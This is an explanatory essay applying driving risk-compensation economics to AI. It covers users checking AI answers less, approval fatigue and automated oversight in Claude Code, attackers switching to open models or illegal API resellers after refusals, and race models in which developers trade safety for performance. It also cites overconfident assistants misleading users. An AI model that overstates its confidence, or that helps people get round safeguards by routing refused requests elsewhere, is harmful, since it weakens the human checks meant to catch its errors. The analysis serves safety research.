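Whether NHTSA's estimates of lives saved would reveal riskier driving depends on how the agency measured each device's effectiveness.

NHTSA bases its estimates of effectiveness on real crashes involving production vehicles, not on laboratory tests. Kahane (2015), in *Lives saved by vehicle safety technologies*, then takes the number of people who died each year and calculates how many more would have died in vehicles without the equipment. If D is the number of deaths and e is the share of deaths that a device prevents, the number of lives saved is

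D × e/(1 − e)

For belts and airbags, e usually has to be estimated by comparing people who were in crashes with and without the device. This comparison measures how much more survivable the device makes a crash, but leaves out any crash that happened because the driver felt safer. Winston and colleagues objected on these grounds to press reports that airbags had saved 3,000 people, because the reports assumed that all 3,000 would have been in the same crashes without an airbag.

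The formula can even credit a device with more lives when people drive less carefully. Suppose 100 people would die without the device, and it prevents 20% of deaths in a crash:

| Change in crashes | People who die | Lives saved by the formula | Lives actually saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| 10% more | 88 | 22 | 12 |
| 25% more | 100 | 25 | 0 |

With 25% more crashes, the device saves nobody, but the formula still gives a total of 25 lives saved. It counts people who survive the extra crashes as saved by the device, as if those crashes would have happened without it. It also doesn't subtract any additional pedestrian deaths.

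Estimates for devices that prevent crashes are less vulnerable to this problem. To evaluate antilock brakes, NHTSA compared the crash rates of cars with and without them. The comparison would have included any extra crashes caused by drivers' response to the brakes, and this kind of evidence revealed the problem with cars running off the road.

Simons and colleagues' estimate of the benefits of all the standards combines both kinds of device. The part from belts, airbags and stronger structures probably includes little or no allowance for riskier driving. But they put total benefits at more than 16 times total costs, so riskier driving would have to cancel about 90% of the gain before the standards as a whole cost more than they were worth.

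### How large the offset is

Riskier driving is unlikely to have completely offset the benefit of seat belts. On the linear estimates, each extra percentage point of belt use saves 136 people inside cars a year and may lead to 18 more deaths outside them, which would offset about 13% of the lives saved inside cars. The net gain of 118 lives a year is a little more than two standard errors above zero if the two estimates are independent.

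The total offset for belts could be larger, because it includes people inside cars who died because of riskier driving. If we accept NHTSA's expected 252 lives per point and attribute the whole shortfall to drivers' behavior, the offset is 53%, or about 70% with the logarithmic estimate. Both figures are better treated as upper limits, because NHTSA's figure was probably too high and the people who obeyed the laws were probably more careful than those who didn't. The evidence fits an offset from zero to about half, and the lack of a clear rise in deaths outside cars makes the lower end more likely.

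Data on individual drivers are consistent with riskier driving having offset anywhere from none to more than 100% of the safety benefit of airbags, and insurance claims don't narrow the range. Antilock brakes saved fewer lives than engineers had hoped, but some of the shortfall occurred because drivers used them incorrectly, so the share due to riskier driving is unknown. The best evidence for an offset near 100% comes from taxi drivers and racing drivers, who earn more by driving faster.

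## Whether AI users and developers offset safety measures

Economists have half a century of accident records and can still say only that riskier driving offset between none and about half of the benefit of seat belts. AI has no comparable records, so the evidence consists of laboratory experiments on how people check AI answers, a few accounts of what attackers and developers have done, and economic models of competition.

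People who think a system is safe may check its work less, and people whose requests it refuses may turn to a less restricted model. A developer with a safer system may give it more autonomy or release it sooner. Of these responses, researchers have most carefully measured how much users check the system's work.

### Checking less

Peltzman's driver weighed speed against danger, and someone using an AI system similarly weighs the effort of checking an answer against the chance of missing a mistake. Suppose a model gets 4% of answers wrong and its user catches half of the errors, which leaves undetected errors in 2% of answers. A better model gets only 2% wrong. Checking as carefully as before would lower the rate of undetected errors to 1%, but if the user stops checking, the rate stays at 2% and the only benefit is the time saved.

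People seem to make this trade. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) describes two experiments, with 340 and 286 people, that varied how hard the AI's explanations were to understand. Easier explanations did more to reduce over-reliance, which means accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong.

Signals that an answer is reliable can make people rely on AI more. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people judged whether AI-written sentences were true, and across ten experiments, separate groups got different kinds of help from an AI assistant. People who saw only search results and extracts of evidence didn't over-rely on the assistant, but people who also saw its verdict or a confidence score did. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people accepted more answers when they had an AI-written explanation than when they had the source document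 or passages from it. They also trusted the AI more, although they trusted the explanation no more than the documents.

Participants in *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) had trouble noticing when an AI's confidence was wrong, and an overconfident AI led them to accept advice they should have rejected. Hu and colleagues found that finished assistants were much more overconfident than their base models. If safety training causes part of this overconfidence, it makes users' checking less effective even when they put in the same effort.

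Warnings and checking tools give people only limited help with wrong AI advice. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reviews a randomized experiment in which 400 people solved logic problems and estimated quantities from images with AI advice. The researchers tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that only implied the answer. Each reduced over-reliance in some conditions, but people generally got no better at telling good advice from bad. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used a fact-checking tool at least once, yet some still accepted wrong answers. Participants agreed more often with a warm chatbot, specifically when it was wrong.

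More trust can sometimes help users, though. On a set of school science questions in *Adjust for Trust* (2025), over-reliance was between 27% and 30%, while under-reliance, the failure to take good advice, was between 41% and 45%. People who used AI every week scored about the same as people who rarely used it. Users would benefit if a safer model led them to accept more of its correct answers.

### Approving code that nobody reads

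Software developers have more at stake than people in a laboratory, because they have to deal with the consequences of their code. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) cites an experiment by Perry and colleagues in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure. Their confidence was misplaced, but this isn't necessarily offsetting, because the assistant was a convenience rather than a safety measure.

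*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 developers, of whom 63% said they required approval or warnings before an AI agent took a risky action. Only 7% reviewed changes with a lot of AI-written code in roughly the same way as other changes, and many looked harder for unnecessary size or complexity. But 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with what agents produce. These developers seem more overwhelmed than complacent, though they may be less careful in practice than they report.

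Users can also start approving requests out of habit. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most requests were probably harmless, so even careful users would be expected to approve most of them. But a safer model can't make users less careful if they already approve everything without reading it.

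*Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a similar problem with a tool for reviewing scientific literature that made people confirm its work at fixed checkpoints. Of the 63 participants, 22 still rated their trust in summaries they hadn't checked as high. The study had no group without checkpoints, so it can't show whether the checkpoints raised or lowered that trust.

Experienced users of Claude Code may be replacing one kind of checking with another. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarizes a study of millions of interactions, in which experienced users individually approved fewer steps but interrupted the agent more often. Counting only approvals would therefore overstate how much supervision they had given up. The study can't separate the effect of experience from differences between people who keep using the tool and people who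 stop.

Together, these results make it quite likely that users offset safety measures to some extent. The size of the effect is unknown because none of these experiments gave people a safer model for months of ordinary work and then counted the errors that got through.

### Taking the request elsewhere

A refusal prevents harm only if the person can't get the same help from another model. Suppose half of the people a model refuses try another one that is 80% as useful for their purpose. Switching then offsets 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%, of the safeguard's benefit. If 95% of them switch to an equally useful model, the offset is 95%, even though the safeguard works perfectly on the first model.

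Attackers use models outside the reach of the leading companies' safeguards. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen AI-assisted attacks increase since September. The agency attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to widely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell access to a company's model without the company's permission. The model's refusals may remain in place, but the company no longer knows who its customer is.

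This evidence shows that substitutes are available and that attackers use them, but not how many attackers switched because a safer model had refused them. Some probably chose an open model because it was cheap. Total usage figures for open models don't show why people switched either. To measure switching after refusals, a researcher would need to follow the people who were refused, which is difficult when they move to another company's service.

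How useful the substitute is also depends on the task. The agency said the attacks exploited no new weaknesses, and an older or weaker model may be good enough for familiar work. Someone who needs the best model has fewer alternatives, since the best open model is about three months behind the best public closed models. A safeguard delays that person, which can still help if defenders use the time.

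Legitimate users can also switch models. Leading models refuse few harmless requests, but a chemist who meets refusals every day might move all their work to a less restricted model. On unrelated tasks, the chemist would then lose the first model's other protections, such as honest reporting of its own mistakes. A strict safeguard could therefore reduce safety, though so far the only support for this is a plausible story.

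### More autonomy and earlier release

Anthropic's auto mode is a clear case of a developer using a safety measure to give a system more freedom. Automatic checks replace most of the approvals users used to give, so Claude can work for hours without stopping. Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans after finding that it matched or beat manual review on every measure the company tested. Users at business customers that adopted it completed about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code).

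Whether this offsets the safety measure depends on how much safer each change became. As with crashes, 25% more changes would cancel a 20% cut in harm per change. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, and the teams that adopted auto mode may already have been busier than the rest.

Safeguards have also affected release dates. Fable 5's strict biology classifier made the model less dangerous, but Anthropic estimates that it also allowed the company to release the model to the public weeks or months sooner. These are individual decisions by one company, which had reasons to publicize them, so they aren't enough to establish how developers usually respond.

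### Racing for performance

In a 2022 working paper, Robert Trager, Nicholas Emery-Xu and colleagues modeled how competition affects developers' tendency to offset safety measures. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* presents an interactive version of this safety-performance tradeoff (SPT) model. It opens with a hypothetical case in which researchers discover a cheap way to align AI systems and every company learns to use it, yet a few years later the systems are as risky as before. In the model, each company chooses among combinations of safety and performance. A company can use the discovery to increase safety at the same performance or to increase performance at the same risk, and it needs performance to beat its rivals.

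Consider a small example with two companies. Each chooses a level of performance, p. If a company wins the race, it avoids disaster with probability e^(−p²/S), where S measures how good safety methods are. Winning without a disaster is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0. If the chances of winning are proportional to performance, one company's expected payoff is

p₁/(p₁ + p₂) × e^(−p₁²/S)

Each company raises p until the better chance of winning no longer makes up for the greater risk of disaster. When S is 4, both choose p = 1, and the risk of disaster is 1 − e^(−1/4), or 22%. If research doubles S to 8, both raise p to 1.41, and the risk is still 22%. It would have fallen to 12% if they had kept p at 1.

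The result changes if the odds of winning depend on the difference in performance rather than the ratio. The last row of the table shows this case, in which company 1 wins with probability e^p₁/(e^p₁ + e^p₂).

| Companies' situation | Performance when S = 4 | Performance when S = 8 | Risk when S = 4 | Risk when S = 8 | Share of safety gain offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither can exceed p = 1 | 1 | 1 | 22% | 12% | 0% |
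| Ratio decides, neither can exceed p = 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 | 22% | 16% | 46% |
| Ratio decides, no limit | 1 | 1.41 | 22% | 22% | 100% |
| Difference decides, no limit | 1 | 2 | 22% | 39% | 266% |

Total risk rises in the last case because the same percentage improvement is worth more when both systems perform better. When both companies' performance is 1, a 1% improvement raises a company's chance of winning by about 0.5% in relative terms. When both are at 2, it raises that chance by about 1%, so each company will accept more danger to get it. If the ratio of their performance decides who wins, the gain is 0.5% at every level, so the companies always settle on the same risk.

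Modeling Cooperation considers an actual rise in risk highly unlikely in practice, because it would require both a particular rule for deciding the winner and a safety method that works at every level of performance. A method that only makes today's systems safer gives companies little reason to build riskier ones.

The limits on p matter just as much. Companies already at their performance limit cannot convert better safety into more performance, so better safety lowers the risk. In the second row, safety research has no effect until S reaches 5.76, and then it begins to help. Modeling Cooperation draws the odd conclusion that safety research may be most useful when companies care least about safety. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model of races between countries, similarly finds that when rivals are holding back from the riskiest technologies, their response can weaken or reverse the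 benefit of making those technologies safer.

The companies accept less risk when they would lose more in a disaster. If any disaster also makes each company lose 1, which is the value of winning, then in the ratio case both choose p = 0.71 when S is 4, and the risk is 12% instead of 22%. Doubling S still leaves the risk at 12%, because better safety methods alone change how capable the systems are, not how much risk the companies accept.

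### Where the alignment tax enters

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, put the alignment tax into a model of this kind. Companies buy computation and divide it between safety and performance. The odds that a company avoids causing a disaster are

s = A × X^α / p^θ

where X is the computation spent on safety, α is how well safety responds to it, and A is a constant. The exponent θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises, so a high θ means a large tax. Performance itself grows as computation to the power β.

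If a company doubles both kinds of spending, s, the odds against causing a disaster, changes by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). With α and β at 0.5 and the safety tax θ at 2, the factor is 0.71, so odds of 4 to 1 (80% safe) fall to 2.8 to 1 (74%). Jensen and colleagues found that cheaper computation makes identical competitors less safe when θ is greater than α/β, and safer when it is smaller. They checked this by computing many examples but did not prove it. The finding concerns cheaper computation, not cheaper safety, but it gives a reason to care about the tax even if customers never notice it, because with a low tax, companies that can afford more computation become safer as they grow.

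The tax can even be negative if people will only buy safe products, and Jensen and colleagues give self-driving cars as an example. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) argues that businesses that build on an AI model lose money when it makes mistakes, so the developer can charge them more for a safer one. Competition among those businesses generally increases the developer's investment in safety. The analysis covers lower-impact errors, not disasters that harm people outside the market.

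Real people may also care more about their place in a race than about the level of danger. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a simulated race in which falling behind drove participants to choose unsafe development over safe development. If companies behave this way, a safety discovery might change their choices less than the trade-off model predicts, because the company that was behind would still be behind. But companies may behave differently, because they have far more to lose than volunteers in a simple game.

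### A developer with no rivals

A lab can completely offset a safety improvement even without competitors. *Notes on risk compensation* models a single AI lab that chooses how much capability, C, to deploy at a given level of safety, S. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−C/S). If the lab avoids catastrophe, its payoff is C + k, where k is how much better life without AI is than the catastrophe. The lab's best choice is C = S − k, or zero if S is less than k.

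If k = 1, the lab deploys nothing when S is 1 or less, so there is no risk. When S is 2, it deploys 1 unit of capability and the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 61%. When S is 4, it deploys 3 units and the chance falls to 47%. In this example, better safety methods make catastrophe more likely because they make it worthwhile to deploy more capability. If capability, C, were capped at 1, raising S from 2 to 4 would instead increase the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 61% to 78%.

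A commenter on the essay objected that labs were holding back little capability that they could later release. That was a good reason to expect a small offset at the time, but it is weaker now because OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly both have much stronger models than they have released. If caution keeps those models private, a safety breakthrough could lead to their release.

### What carries over from driving

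AI users who dislike a safety measure can switch models in a few minutes. Drivers who dislike a safety rule can drive differently, but they can't easily buy a new car without a seat belt. Estimates for drivers therefore leave out switching, which could be a large response among AI users. A national rule wouldn't prevent all switching, because it can't remove open models that people have already downloaded.

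Drivers responded most clearly to devices they could feel working. Users notice when a model refuses a request, but they would have to check roughly 1,200 answers from each version of a model to be fairly sure that its error rate had fallen from 2% to 1%. They are more likely to respond to a label or a company's reputation than to the change itself. Developers test their models before release, so they know much more about what has changed.

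To offset a safety measure, drivers also needed a way to gain from the extra safety. AI users can save time by leaving work unchecked, and developers can gain customers by releasing a stronger model. Developers are more like racing drivers than commuters, since they know their machines well and a small lead can be worth a lot. *Notes on risk compensation* makes a similar comparison with NASCAR, the American racing series, where the evidence for a large offset seems especially strong. But a developer short of computing capacity is more like a driver in heavy traffic, who can't go faster however safe the car is.

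The developer also controls most of what determines the risk, including the model's abilities, safeguards and release date. Much of the harm from a bad decision would fall on other people, as it does when a driver hits a pedestrian. Economic theory predicts a larger offset when other people bear the harm, though the studies of drivers gave this prediction little support. Modeling Cooperation adds that new technologies often lack regulation. For drivers, speed limits restrict how much of a car's safety they can exchange for speed.

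### When more use is the benefit

Some apparent offsetting is the increased use that the safeguard was meant to allow. *Notes on risk compensation* points out that if aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and fewer planes would crash. Safer planes led to more flights and, for a time, more accidents, but few people would give up air travel to reverse that increase in accidents. Similarly, if auto mode left the total harm from code changes the same, customers would still get 25% more code changes.

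Likewise, counting only the extra risk from Fable 5's earlier release would leave out what lawyers and programmers gained from having a better model sooner.

As with drivers and pedestrians, this reply is strongest when the people who take the risk also get the benefit. In the example of the lab with no rivals, the expected payoff to the lab rises from 1 with no deployment to 1.21 when S is 2 and 1.89 when S is 4. The chance of avoiding catastrophe falls from 100% to 61% and then 47%. The extra capability benefits the lab, but people outside it face the same catastrophe and may benefit much less.
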